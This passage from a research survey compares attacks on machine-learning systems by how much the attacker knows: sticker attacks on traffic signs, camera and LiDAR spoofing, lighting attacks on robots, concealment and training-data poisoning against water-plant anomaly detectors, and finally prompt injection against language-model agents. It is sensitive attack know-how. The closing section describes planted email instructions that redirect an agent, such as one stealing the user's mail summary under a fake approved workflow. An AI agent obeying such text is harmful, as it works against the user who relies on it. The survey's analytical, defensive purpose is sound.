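The last term makes the attack work across conditions. In it, $x_i$ is a picture of the sign under one set of conditions, $f_\theta$ is the model, and $J$ measures how far the model's output is from $y^*$, the wrong label the attacker wants. $T_i$ shifts and distorts the change to fit the sign's position in that picture. $\mathbb{E}$ averages over pictures drawn from $X^V$, the range of conditions the attacker expects. The other terms keep the change practical. $M$ confines it to chosen parts of the sign, $\|M\delta\|_p$ measures its size, $\lambda$ sets how heavily that size is penalised, and NPS penalises colours that a printer can't reproduce.

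An attacker applies knowledge of the scene through $X^V$. Suppose sticker A fools the model in every picture taken from nearby but in none from far away, while sticker B fools it in 70% of pictures at either distance. An attacker who expects both distances equally often would choose B, which averages 70% against A's 50%, but one who knows that the camera only reads the sign from nearby would choose A.

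Eykholt and colleagues represented different conditions with both real photographs of signs and computer-made variations, because they thought the variations alone might miss some physical effects. They attacked two sign classifiers they had built themselves, LISA-CNN and GTSRB-CNN. The attack was white-box, meaning that they had full access to the classifier, including its architecture and parameters.

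| Altered sign | Classifier | Success from 15 fixed positions | Success in video from a moving car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign, whole poster | LISA-CNN | 100% | 100% |
| Stop sign, abstract stickers | LISA-CNN | 100% | 84.8% |
| Stop sign, graffiti-like stickers | LISA-CNN | 67% | not reported |
| Right-turn sign, altered arrow | LISA-CNN | 73% | not reported |
| Stop sign, abstract stickers | GTSRB-CNN | 80% | 87.5% |

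The fixed positions were 5 to 40 feet from the sign, at various angles. For the video tests, a phone on a car filmed the approach from about 250 feet away at up to 20 mph, and the researchers classified every tenth frame. They counted an attack as successful only if the model gave the wrong label they had chosen, which for the stop signs was a speed limit.

These results show that a physical change could keep working as the view changed. They don't show how much the attacker's knowledge of the conditions helped, because no attacker in the study prepared for the wrong conditions.

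The closest the researchers came to such a test was to vary the cropping. The classifiers took pictures already cropped to the sign, and the researchers had cropped each one by hand to match the pictures they used to design the attack. When they instead cropped at random, keeping most of the sign in view, the abstract stickers produced the chosen label 70% of the time on LISA-CNN and 60% on GTSRB-CNN, but still caused some error 90% and 100% of the time. Knowing how the system crops its pictures therefore seems to matter more to an attacker who wants a particular error than to one who would accept any error. The effect was also much smaller than in the digit experiment by Suciu and colleagues, who compared their hidden border of pixels to an unknown camera angle, though the attacker in that experiment also lacked the model.

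A car's camera images aren't cropped to the sign, so the car needs a detector, a model that finds signs in the whole scene. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) objected that the altered signs didn't work on detectors. Eykholt and colleagues answered that they had set out to attack only classifiers and had since extended RP2 to a detector. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019), which recounts the dispute, proposes putting a dotted sticker on the camera instead of the sign. The attacker then doesn't have to alter each object but needs physical access to the camera.

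### What the camera does to a picture

A camera's sensor records raw measurements, which an image signal processor (ISP) turns into a picture by filling in missing colours, removing noise, sharpening edges and adjusting brightness. The ISP may smooth away a small pattern that fools a model, as if it were noise, or sharpening might make the pattern stronger. *All You Need is RAW* (2021) notes that ISP hardware is proprietary and that its users don't know how it behaves, so an employee of the manufacturer might have an advantage.

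Phan, Mannan and Heide (2021), in *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines*, measured how much an attack's success depends on the camera's image signal processor (ISP). They used one image classifier with four ISPs: two commercial chips (the Movidius Myriad 2 and the ARM Mali C71) and two simple programs. The basic program only fills in missing colours, and the smoothing program also filters out noise. In each test, the attacker had access to the classifier and designed the attack for one of the four ISPs.

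| ISP the attack was designed for | Movidius | ARM | Smoothing program | Basic program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movidius | 93.5% | 28.4% | 31.3% | 39.7% |
| ARM | 34.3% | 94.4% | 14.5% | 18.7% |
| Smoothing program | 29.8% | 18.9% | 97.3% | 94.3% |
| Basic program | 25.2% | 23.3% | 40.4% | 98.2% |

When the attacker had the right ISP, at least 93% of attacks succeeded. With the wrong one, between 14.5% and 40.4% succeeded in all but one case. The true gap is larger, because attacks with the right ISP counted as successes only if the classifier gave the wrong label the researchers had chosen, while any error counted with the wrong ISP. The attacker had the classifier throughout, so the gap is a fairly clean measure of how much knowing the sensor's processing helps.

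Attacks designed for the smoothing program worked 94.3% of the time on the basic one, but only 40.4% of attacks designed for the basic program worked on the smoothing one. A pattern that works despite smoothing will usually work without it. Xu and colleagues found a similar asymmetry between two PDF detectors. In both cases, an attacker who is unsure of the target does better to prepare for the system that is harder to fool.

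Phan and colleagues also designed attacks that fool one camera but not others, by penalizing any change that affected the classifier's answer when another ISP processed the image. The attacks succeeded more than 92% of the time on the intended ISP and no more than 4.8% of the time on any other. A company that checked a suspicious image with a different camera from the one in its cars might therefore find nothing wrong.

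The researchers needed access to the chips but not to their documentation. They ran raw images through each chip and trained a neural network to imitate its output, in effect building a surrogate model of the camera. The first networks produced convincing pictures but often guided the attack badly, so the researchers trained them further on slightly altered images. Rules on who can obtain a chip may therefore matter as much as rules on who can read its documentation.

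However, the attacker in these tests altered the raw data inside the camera, which nobody can do from the roadside. In a more realistic test, the researchers displayed altered pictures on a monitor and photographed them through one of two lenses, with the same ISP behind both. About 90% of the attacks fooled the classifier through the lens they were designed for, but under 10% did through the other. The monitor stayed directly in front of the camera, though, and the pictures were of general subjects, not road scenes. An attacker on a real road would have to account for both the sensor and the changing view.

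### Why a laser scanner's timing matters

Many self-driving cars also use LiDAR, a scanner that fires laser pulses and times their reflections. If a reflection returns after time $t$, the scanner places a point at distance

$$d=\frac{ct}{2},$$

where $c$ is the speed of light. Light travels about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so a false return that arrives one nanosecond later puts the point 15 centimetres further away. To draw a convincing car, an attacker needs very precise control of when the scanner receives each false return.

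An early attack, from 2015, sent the scanner's own pulses back to it. This required no knowledge of the scanner, but the attacker couldn't answer a pulse before receiving it, so the fake object couldn't appear closer than the attacker's own device. To put an object directly in front of a car, the attacker has to fire before the scanner's pulse arrives, and so must know when it is coming. *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019) explains that this was possible because the scanner fired its pulses in a consistent sequence, which let the attacker choose where the false points would appear.

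Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, call an attack white-box if it needs the sensor's scan pattern in advance and black-box if it doesn't. These labels refer only to knowledge of the sensor and don't indicate whether the attacker knows the model that interprets the points.

Sato and colleagues tested nine scanners. Nearly all earlier researchers had worked with only one, the Velodyne VLP-16, on which they had placed up to about 200 false points. With better equipment, Sato and colleagues placed more than 6,000, enough to form recognisable cars, people and text. Earlier research had assumed that attackers could place a pattern of their choice, but of the nine scanners, this was true only of the VLP-16.

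### Randomised timing and coded pulses

Many newer scanners vary the interval between pulses at random, or give their pulses a code (a "fingerprint") and ignore returns that lack it. According to *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026), manufacturers introduced these features to stop scanners from interfering with one another. The features also prevent an attacker from using advance knowledge of the scan pattern to make a chosen fake object appear in the scan.

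An attacker can hide an object from a scanner without knowing when the scanner will fire. Sato and colleagues developed a method that floods the scanner with pulses, so that false returns drown out the real ones. It removed over 5,000 points from an area of 10 by 10 metres, and Newswise's *Autonomous vehicle technology vulnerable to road object spoofing and vanishing attacks* reports that the team concealed five real cars from a newer scanner. The attacker needed to know the timing only to add a chosen object, and removing a real one may be the more dangerous error.

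Neither feature fully protects even against added objects. *A Survey on Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-based Machine Learning Perception* (2024) reports that Sato and colleagues achieved a success rate above 35% on industry-grade detectors despite randomised timing. If the random variation is small, an attacker can still place some points roughly where they want them. Some firing rates can also match the fingerprint by chance. The survey suggests that firing many lasers at once is a stronger obstacle, because the attacker would have to respond to all of them.

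Fingerprinting stopped the original flooding method, which did not need knowledge of the scanner's timing. Researchers later got around this defence with an adaptive version that uses partial knowledge of the timing, so that knowledge became useful to attackers again.

Research from 2026 still divides along these lines. *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026) describes an attack on the software that a vehicle or robot uses to work out its position from laser scans. The attack injects false points in shapes the attacker chooses, which requires knowing the scan pattern. According to the paper, it will probably be less effective against scanners with randomised timing or coded pulses. By contrast, *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* argues that no existing feature is sufficient protection against flooding attacks, since a car may still fail to detect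 pedestrians.

*A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (2026) presents a scanner chip whose designers assume that the attacker may know how the defence works. The attacker still can't predict the random settings that the scanner picks for each pulse. Gmail's scrambled file-type detector uses a similar idea, but a leaked key would remain useful until Google changed it. A scanner that picks new settings for every pulse has no lasting secret for an employee to leak, as long as nobody can predict its random numbers.

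### Published sign attacks on commercial cars

An attacker who has accounted for the scene and the sensor still has to get past the rest of the car's software. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that an attacker with no knowledge of a commercial car system's internals could consistently fool it in real driving with altered signs. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) investigated whether such attacks worked on commercial cars in general.

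The researchers borrowed or rented four cars from model years 2023 and 2024, each a different model from a list of five that comprised the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. They agreed with the manufacturers not to reveal which four they tested, so they call the cars C1 to C4. They then recreated RP2, SIB and FTE, three published attacks that hide a sign from the car's AI model. They assumed a black-box attacker, who knows neither the architecture nor the parameters of that AI model, so they designed each attack on one of two public surrogates, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN.

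Three attacks and two surrogates give six versions of each altered sign. The researchers drove each car towards each version three times, at 5 mph on an empty rooftop car park in sunny weather. They counted an attack as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

| Car and sign | Versions that worked | Did the car remember the sign? |
|---|---|---|
| C1, stop sign | 0 of 6 | no |
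| C2, stop sign | 2 of 6 | yes |
| C2, 25 mph limit | 0 of 6 | yes |
| C3, 25 mph limit | 0 of 6 | yes |
| C4, 25 mph limit | 0 of 6 | yes |

Only 2 of the 30 combinations (6.7%) worked. The original papers had reported an average success rate of 51.6% when they transferred these attacks between research models. FTE had the highest reported rate, 89.8%, and had also fooled one unidentified commercial car. It failed on all four cars here, which suggests that an attack's success on one car is weak evidence that it will work on others.

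The two successful versions worked in all three runs. RP2 worked on C2 only when the researchers designed it on Faster R-CNN, and SIB only when they designed it on YOLO v5. Knowing more about C2's model might have helped them choose the right surrogate. But there were only six versions to try, so an attacker who could rent a C2 could find the two that worked in an afternoon. As with the PDF detectors, testing the target can replace knowledge of its design.

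Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. This seems optimistic, because the figure includes every car sold by five brands, although they tested one model from each of four.

### A car that remembers signs

While investigating why so many attacks failed, Wang and colleagues found that the software in C2, C3 and C4 stores the type and position of a detected sign until the car has passed it. They parked each car, showed it a sign for one to three seconds, hid the sign for up to a minute, and then drove past the place where it had been. These three cars still displayed the sign at the right point every time.

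This makes hiding a sign much harder. If the car detects the sign even briefly during its approach, the attack fails. Making a false sign appear becomes easier, because a single brief detection is enough. Suppose the approach contains $m$ moments, each just long enough for the car to register a sign, and an attack succeeds at moment $j$ with probability $f_j$. If the moments are independent, the overall chances of success are

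$$P(\text{hide})=\prod_{j=1}^{m} f_j, \qquad P(\text{appear})=1-\prod_{j=1}^{m}(1-f_j).$$

If an attack has a 50% chance of working at each of five moments as the car approaches, hiding a real sign succeeds about 3% of the time because it must work at all five, while showing a false sign succeeds about 97% of the time because it only has to work once. Earlier studies would have given both attacks a 50% success rate because they averaged over the approach.

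Wang and colleagues used this model and their outdoor measurements with printed stop signs to recalculate the success of the three hiding attacks on research models. The "known model" columns show results for a white-box attacker, and the "other models" columns show the average over six models the attacker didn't have.

| Attack | Known model, average over frames | Known model, with memory | Other models, average over frames | Other models, with memory |
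|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

Even a fully informed attacker would usually fail with RP2 or FTE if the car remembered signs, because the car needs to read a sign only once. With the model known, RP2 succeeded in nearly every frame from more than 20 metres away, but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres. An attack designed to do well on average can easily leave a weak spot like this. An attacker who knew about the memory would concentrate on the weakest distance, or make false signs appear instead of hiding real ones. SIB has a version for hiding signs and one for making them appear, and their recalculated success rates on other models were 12.4% and 64.2% respectively.

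Once memory was included, RP2 and FTE did better on the unknown models than on the known one. This doesn't mean that knowing the model is a handicap, because the known models differed from the six others, and a few models that are easy to fool at every distance can raise the average considerably.

The recalculated figures are also uncertain because they depend on how quickly a car registers a sign, and the tests showed only that one second is enough. At 25 mph, a car covers the last 30 metres in about 2.7 seconds. That is about 3 moments if the car needs a second to register a sign, and over 50 if it needs a twentieth of a second. Wang and colleagues averaged over this range. Their formula also treats the moments as independent, but in the tests on real cars every version either worked in all three runs or failed in all three. If success at one moment makes success at the next more likely,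 hiding a sign is easier than the formula predicts.

Memory can't explain all the failed attacks on the road either. No attack worked on C1, which didn't remember signs, and the only car that any attack fooled was C2, which did. In most of the 30 combinations, the surrogate was probably too different from the car's model. The tests also covered only hiding attacks, so nobody has checked on these cars whether false signs are as easy as the calculation implies.

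The researchers learned about the memory without insider information, by borrowing cars and timing what appeared on the display. An engineer at the manufacturer would already know about it, as well as how fast each car registers a sign and what else the car uses the result for. The researchers could see only the display, so they couldn't tell whether any of the cars would have braked.

### Attacking an indoor robot through its lighting

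The sticker attacker has to find a change that works under whatever conditions the camera operates. In *Shedding Light on VLN Robustness*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) consider an attacker who can change only one of those conditions, the brightness of the lights. Their targets were SPOC and FLaRe, two models that guide a robot through a building according to written instructions.

They call the attack black-box because it doesn't use the models' internals. It has two parts:

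1. The attacker runs the robot's task repeatedly with slightly brighter and slightly darker lights, and keeps moving towards whichever leads it further from its goal. This gives a fixed brightness.
2. During the task, the attacker works out at each step where the robot would head next with the lights on and with them off. If switching would turn it further away from its goal, the attacker switches.

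All the tests took place in a simulator. The robot had to find an object, fetch one or visit every room, and the researchers measured how often it failed tasks it had completed under normal lighting.

| Model and task | One random brightness | Best fixed brightness | Same, with random switching | Same, with timed switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPOC, find | 23% | 60% | 86% | 96% |
| SPOC, fetch | 75% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
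| SPOC, visit rooms | 24% | 52% | 70% | 71% |
| FLaRe, find | 12% | 47% | 48% | 53% |
| FLaRe, fetch | 17% | 69% | 74% | 94% |
| FLaRe, visit rooms | 15% | 57% | 70% | 75% |

The last two columns are the most useful for judging what knowledge contributed, because the attacker switched the lights equally often in both. Knowing where the robot was heading added 1 to 19 percentage points, except in the one task where every attempt had already succeeded. For SPOC, most of the benefit of switching came from the flickering itself, which requires no knowledge of the robot.

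The gain from searching for the best brightness is harder to interpret. The random attacker got one attempt at each task, while the searching attacker kept trying and stopped at the robot's first failure. In the paper's equations, the robot's actions are partly random. If they were random in the tests too, some of these tasks would have failed on a second or third attempt with no change in the lighting.

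"Black-box" also understates the access of an attacker who knows the robot's goal, position and heading, and can restart the same task as often as needed. The attacker needs a working copy of the robot's software and a detailed model of the building to compare lights on with lights off before each step, but doesn't need to know how the robot makes its decisions. Someone who only controlled the lights in a real building would lack the software and the model, which a member of the team that developed or installed the robot might well have.

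## A water plant's anomaly detector: access to sensor readings

An attacker on the road usually controls one object or one sensor. A water plant has dozens of sensors spread over several sites, and someone who gets into its network may be able to falsify readings from some of them. The attacker typically wants to disturb the plant, for instance by making a tank overflow, and to hide this from the plant's anomaly detector by falsifying readings. Experiments on this concealment have varied both what the attacker knows and how many readings the attacker controls (called "leverage" in the FAIL model).

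### How readings check one another

The water level in a tank should change by the inflow minus the outflow. Suppose the inflow is 5, the outflow is 3 and the level rises by 2. A detector compares the change in level with the inflow minus the outflow and sounds an alarm if they differ by more than 1. An attacker wants the operators to think the level is steady.

| What the attacker does | Inflow | Outflow | Level change | Mismatch | Alarm |
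|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 | no |
| Alters the level only | 5 | 3 | 0 | 2 | yes |
| Alters the level only, knowing the threshold | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 | no |
| Alters level and outflow, knowing the relation | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | no |
| Replays old level and outflow readings | 5 | 3 | 0 | 2 | yes |
| Replays all three old readings | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | no |

An attacker who controls only the level reading and knows the threshold can hide half of the rise, but can't hide all of it, whatever else they know. The last two rows show a replay attack, in which the attacker sends readings recorded at a quiet time, when inflow and outflow were both 3. The attacker doesn't need to know the relation between the readings, because genuine readings already satisfy it, but has to replace all three readings.

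In a real plant, the detector has to learn such relations from data. A common type is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses and reconstructs readings, much as the simplest detector in the car study did with messages. If $x_i$ is one of $n$ readings and $\hat{x}_i$ is its reconstruction, the average error is

$$\varepsilon=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\hat{x}_i)^2.$$

The detector raises an alarm when this error, averaged over the last few time steps, exceeds a threshold. The operator might set the threshold so that 99.5% of the errors on normal training data fall below it.

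### Knowledge of the detector and control of readings

*Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (Erba, Taormina and colleagues, 2019) compared three attackers on a detector of this type, using two datasets. BATADAL comes from a simulated water network with 43 readings, and has a year of normal data and 14 attacks. WADI comes from a physical test-bed in Singapore with 82 readings, and has 14 days of normal data and 15 attacks.

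- The replay attacker sends old readings and knows nothing about the detector.
- The black-box attacker knows only that the detector uses deep learning to reconstruct readings. This attacker records normal readings, trains an autoencoder on them, and uses it to turn abnormal readings into more normal-looking ones.
- The white-box attacker knows the detector and its threshold. This attacker repeatedly picks the reading with the largest error, tries other normal values for it, and stops once the total error is below the threshold.

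The "black-box" attacker still has the plant's normal data, much like the "grey-box" attacker with leaked data in the car study. None of the three attackers learns from the real detector's responses during an attack, since a failed attempt could raise the alarm.

The table shows the detection rate, meaning the share of time under attack that the detector flagged. Without concealment, the rate was 60% for BATADAL and 68% for WADI.

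| Readings the attacker can alter | Replay | Black-box | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| BATADAL, all 43 | 0% | 14% | 14% |
| BATADAL, 35 | 69% | 35% | 17% |
| BATADAL, 10 | 78% | 35% | 22% |
| BATADAL, 4 | 68% | 49% | 35% |
| BATADAL, 2 | 73% | 55% | 52% |
| WADI, all 82 | 7% | 31% | 7% |
| WADI, 70 | 55% | 31% | 7% |
| WADI, 20 | 87% | 41% | 7% |
| WADI, 4 | 44% | 27% | 12% |
| WADI, 2 | 49% | 29% | 25% |

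Knowing the detector helped most when the attacker controlled some of the readings but not all. When the attacker controlled 20 of WADI's readings, the white-box attack reduced detection to 7%, while the better of the other two attacks reduced it only to 41%. An attacker who could alter every reading didn't need to know the detector, because replay worked at least as well as the white-box attack on both datasets. With only two readings, the white-box attack lowered the detection rate by just 3 or 4 percentage points more than the black-box attack.

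Erba and colleagues acknowledge that the white-box attack wasn't the best possible. It changed one reading at a time and stopped after a set number of tries, which is probably why it did worse than replay on BATADAL. A fully informed attacker could also use replay.

All the partial-control results in the table also assume that the attacker controls a favourable set of readings. For the white-box and black-box attacks, the researchers chose the readings that each attack had altered most often when free to alter any. An attacker who breaks into a plant gets whichever readings the compromised equipment handles, so the researchers also tested attackers who control all the readings that pass through one of the plant's controllers. On WADI, the white-box attack reduced detection to 12%, compared with 36% for the black-box attack and 64% for replay. On BATADAL, the three were almost equal, at 34%,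 34% and 36%.

That last replay figure is surprising because the researchers conclude that replay backfires unless the attacker controls about 95% of the readings. But in the partial-control tests, they replayed the readings that best suited the white-box attack, and those may be unrelated to one another. Readings from one controller are more likely to be related, and replaying them as a group preserves the relations between them. A replay attacker who knew which readings were linked, as plant engineers normally would, might therefore need to control far fewer than 95% of all readings.

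### When past readings can replace knowledge of the detector

The black-box attack works because the attacker and the detector learn from the same plant. An attacker who can produce readings that fit the plant's normal behaviour doesn't need to know which model checks them. Erba and colleagues tried the same disguised BATADAL readings on two other types of neural network, and detection fell from 63% to 12% on one and from 67% to 18% on the other.

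The attacker may not need much data. With a quarter of BATADAL's normal readings, the black-box attacker reduced detection to 16%, almost as low as with the full year's data. With a tenth, detection fell to 25%. On WADI, a tenth of the data worked slightly better than all of it. For a twentieth, about 16 hours, the paper gives two conflicting figures, 24% and 50%. But the researchers drew the samples at random from the whole recording, so even a small sample covered a wide range of conditions. An attacker who intercepted readings for a few consecutive days might see much less variety and do worse.

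Read-only access to a plant's readings helps an attacker, though less than the ability to alter them. The black-box attacker who could alter one controller's readings could also see all the others. When the researchers stopped the attacker from seeing the others, detection rose from 34% to 39% on BATADAL and from 36% to 45% on WADI.

Newer research also suggests that an attacker can replace much of the missing knowledge with data. *Quantifying and Prioritizing Stealthy Source-Manipulation Threats Against Multi-Source Anomaly Detectors* (Chebolu, Mallick and colleagues, 2026) studied a hydraulic test rig with 17 sensor channels, whose readings other models use to judge the condition of parts such as the pump. White-box attacks shifted these models' outputs by a median of 0.155 standard units. Attacks built on surrogates of the same design shifted them by between 0.058 and 0.156, and those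 built on a different design shifted them by 0.089. Using a linear approximation of the detector, the researchers estimate that these attacks hardly changed its error.

*Design and Detection of Covert Man-in-the-Middle Cyberattacks on Water Treatment Plants* (2025) describes an attacker who estimates a model of the process from data, a technique called system identification. In simulations of a plant that adds fluoride to water, the attacker could change the process while sending normal-looking readings. One of the two detectors tested, PASAD, remained fairly reliable, particularly when the attacker's model was inaccurate or the sensors were noisy.

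However, normal readings don't show how the plant would respond to an attack. Some attackers need this information because they have to start altering readings before the disturbance begins. In an earlier study by Zizzo and colleagues, summarised in *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026), the attacker hid real attacks on the SWaT water-treatment test-bed by altering an average of 2.87 of its 12 monitored sensors. Erba, Murillo and colleagues objected in *On Practical Realization of Evasion Attacks for Industrial Control Systems* (2024) that this attacker needs an accurate model of the plant under abnormal conditions. An outsider could hardly record such conditions without causing them, which would risk setting off the alarm. An engineer with access to the plant's simulation software might already have a suitable model.

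### When too little control defeats full knowledge

In BATADAL, a white-box attacker who could falsify two readings reduced detection only from 60% to 52%, because the other 41 readings still showed the disturbance and the attacker could not make them consistent with the false ones. In WADI, falsifying two readings reduced detection to 25%, so an operator cannot treat any fixed number of compromised readings as safe.

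In the tank example, let $b_o$ be the change to the outflow reading and $b_l$ the change to the level reading. Together they change the balance by $-(b_o+b_l)$, so the detector can't detect any pair of changes that add up to zero, such as +2 and −2. An attacker who can change only one reading can't cancel its effect on the balance. In a linear detector, an undetectable combination always exists if the attacker can make more independent changes than the detector has independent checks.

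Chebolu and colleagues looked for combinations of sensor changes that the anomaly detector on their hydraulic rig would miss. The detector used 8 checks and caught 82.8% of random changes to a single channel. The researchers then considered attackers who controlled one to four channels and wanted to mislead one of the models that judge the condition of the rig's parts. In 64.7% of these cases, the attacker could shift the model's output without changing the detector's error, to a linear approximation. Good performance on random faults is therefore weak evidence that a detector can resist someone who knows what it checks. A version of the detector with 85 checks had no exact blind spots of this kind.

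Knowing how the plant uses its readings also helped the attacker. An attacker who knew only the detector, and so made the changes that were hardest to detect, caused a false reassurance (for example, that a worn part was healthy) in 5.1% to 7.3% of cases. One who also knew the model that used the readings did so in 11.9% to 16.9% of cases. The better-informed attacker set off more alarms but also caused more undetected errors in four of the five repetitions, mainly when the changes were small.

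The remedy is to add a check that the attacker doesn't control. Chebolu and colleagues demonstrated this with a model that predicted crop yields from five data sources. Six of the 31 possible combinations of compromised sources had a harmful blind spot. Adding a direct check on fertiliser use reduced the six to two, and adding another on the area planted eliminated those. In the tank example, a second level gauge on a separate connection would provide such a check, and would work even if the attacker knew about it.

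Defending against an attacker who controls every reading is harder, because no trustworthy reading remains for comparison. *Attack Detection using Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) uses TimesFM, a general forecasting model, to predict the next readings from recent ones. In a simulation, this method detected an attack that replayed old readings on all sensors at once, perhaps because the old readings didn't continue naturally from the ones just before them. It might miss a replay by an attacker who knew about the forecasting model and waited until the old readings would fit the current ones.

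### Altering the archive

Plants store past readings in an archive, and the detector may learn what is normal from those records. Someone who can edit the archive could therefore change what the detector learns, not just the live readings it checks. In *Blind Concealment from Reconstruction-based Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, Walita, Erba and colleagues (2023) planted backdoors in detectors. Inserting the trigger into the readings during an attack reduced the detection rate by 47.7 percentage points.

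Cruder poisoning can also work. Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, added records of attacks to SWaT's normal training data. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct. When the added records amounted to 1% of the data, the score of the best detector, a neural network that reads sequences, fell from 0.881 to 0.440. The score of principal component analysis, a much older statistical method, started at 0.813 and fell by no more than 0.045 in any test, even when the added records amounted to 10% of the data.

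The attacker knew the features and the system's general design. In one version, the attacker also chose the attack records closest to the average of the normal data, but at low doses this often did less harm than choosing at random. The researchers warn that a better selection method could do more harm. They also kept the data for setting the alarm threshold clean, but an attacker with access to the archive might corrupt that data too.

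### From test-beds to working plants

Erba and colleagues ran their detector live on the WADI test-bed and repeated five of its attacks. It detected four of them when they were unconcealed, but none when they were hidden by either white-box or black-box concealment. The black-box method took only about 5 milliseconds per set of readings. The researchers let the attacker alter every reading and simulated the alterations, so they didn't test whether an attacker could intercept the readings.

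The attacks were much less effective when Erba, Murillo and colleagues emulated the controllers and communications of the BATADAL water system, with random delays and lost messages. The black-box attack, with control of all the readings, reduced detection from 86% to 81% for one disturbance, from 100% to 80% for another and from 25% to 11% for a third. Replaying a few readings raised detection in several cases, once from 35% to 47%. Some replay attempts also caused network errors that left readings stuck at old values, with effects the attacker couldn't have planned. Tests on recorded data therefore probably overstate what an intruder could do, at least without practice on similar equipment.

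Detectors may also do worse in working plants. Blakely (2026), in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, tested 11 detectors on a simulated chemical process and on recordings from a real facility that circulates liquid sodium. He added the same types of artificial disturbance to both and allowed false alarms on 0.1% of normal readings. On the simulator, the older statistical methods caught every instance of six of the seven disturbances at the second of four severity levels. Detection rates on the real facility's data didn't match those from the simulator, and the neural networks did worst. Detectors that ranked high on one process tended to rank high on the other, so a test-bed may help an operator choose a detector without showing how many attacks it will catch.

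Neither process was a water plant, and Blakely's disturbances weren't designed to evade a particular detector. Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison between white-box, black-box and replay attackers on data from a working water plant. *A Roadmap to Available ICS Datasets and Testbeds for Cybersecurity Research* (2026) explains that safety, confidentiality and the need to keep plants running make such data hard to collect, and that testbeds cover only some of the equipment in use. *PIA* (2026) presents a new detector based on physical relations but still tests it on BATADAL's simulated network. The shortage also affects defences that learn from examples of attacks. *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2025) trains detectors on altered copies of SWaT's recorded attacks, but few working plants would have such recordings.

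These experiments leave out the human operators of a working plant. The 2025 study of the fluoride process reviewed real incidents and found that attackers can already disrupt water-treatment plants, but that manual intervention has so far prevented contamination.

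## Language-model agents: knowledge of the deployment around the model

A language-model agent is a language model with tools that let it act, for example by searching an inbox, editing a file or sending money. It calls a tool, reads the result, decides on the next step, and repeats this until the task is done. Its input is mostly text, so someone who can put text in front of it, by sending an email or editing a web page, may be able to change what it does.

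In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that a language model reads, in order to redirect the model. Unlike poisoning of the training data, this leaves the model itself unchanged. The attacker usually controls only a single email, page or file, and may or may not know about the rest of the agent's environment, including what else it reads.

### What surrounds the model

Thousands of companies may use the same model. A deployment differs from the others in what surrounds the model:

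- **Standing instructions**, often called the system prompt, are text that the operator writes and the model reads before every task. They set rules and may give the user's name.
- **Tools** each have a name, a description and a list of arguments, such as the recipient and amount of a payment.
- **Data formats** determine how emails, files and tool results appear to the model as text.
- **The user** has a name, a job and a current request.
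- **Defences** include filters that scan incoming text and rules about which actions the agent may take.

Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, describe the attack as a search for the text $x_{\text{adv}}$ that achieves

$$\max_{x_{\text{adv}}}\;P_\theta\big(y^*\mid C(x_{\text{fixed}},\,x_{\text{adv}})\big).$$

Here $y^*$ is the output the attacker wants, such as an agreement to send an email, and $P_\theta$ is the probability that the model produces it. $x_{\text{fixed}}$ contains the standing instructions, the user's request and the tool definitions. $C$ inserts the attacker's text into something the agent reads. An attacker who doesn't know $x_{\text{fixed}}$ can look for one text that works across many plausible versions of it, much as the designers of road-sign stickers averaged over viewing conditions.

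Hofer and colleagues also point out that the agent already has most of the details an attack needs. An attacker can inject a request to send an email without naming the tool that sends it, because the tool's definition is in the agent's input. This is a reason to expect some knowledge of the deployment to help an attacker less than it would against a malware detector.

### Why it helps to fit the task

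A language model receives its standing instructions, the user's request and the contents of an email as one sequence of text. Markers show where each part begins, but nothing in the model's design keeps the parts separate. The model has to judge which instructions belong to the task, because ignoring every instruction in an email would be safe but of little use to someone who asks it to do what a colleague's email requests.

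Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On Task, Off Track*, give the example of a user who asks a model to announce a workshop that starts at 10 a.m. A planted instruction to give the time as 11 a.m. in the announcement is easier to mistake for part of the task than one to abandon the announcement and print an unrelated word.

They also measured how likely a model was to give the attacker's preferred answers before any injection. The median gap in average log-probability between the correct answer and a wrong one was 53% to 74% smaller when the wrong answer was based on the correct one than when it was unrelated. An injection probably has to shift the model's probabilities less to produce an answer based on the correct one.

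Filters have a similar problem. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) tested two classifiers on pairs of emails that were identical except for one clause. In the manipulative version, that clause claimed an authorisation the user hadn't given. The classifiers scored 0.43 and 0.59, where the score is the chance of rating a random manipulative email as more suspicious than a random harmless one, and guessing would score 0.5. They could hardly have done much better, since the email alone doesn't show what the user has authorised.

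*ARGUS* (2026) calls an injection "context-aware" if the attacker writes it for the current task and aims it at the decision the surrounding text is meant to inform. One test attack in *LivePI* (2026) is an email that tries to steal a summary of the user's mail by presenting the request as part of an approved workflow. An employee could describe a real workflow instead of inventing one, as an outsider has to.

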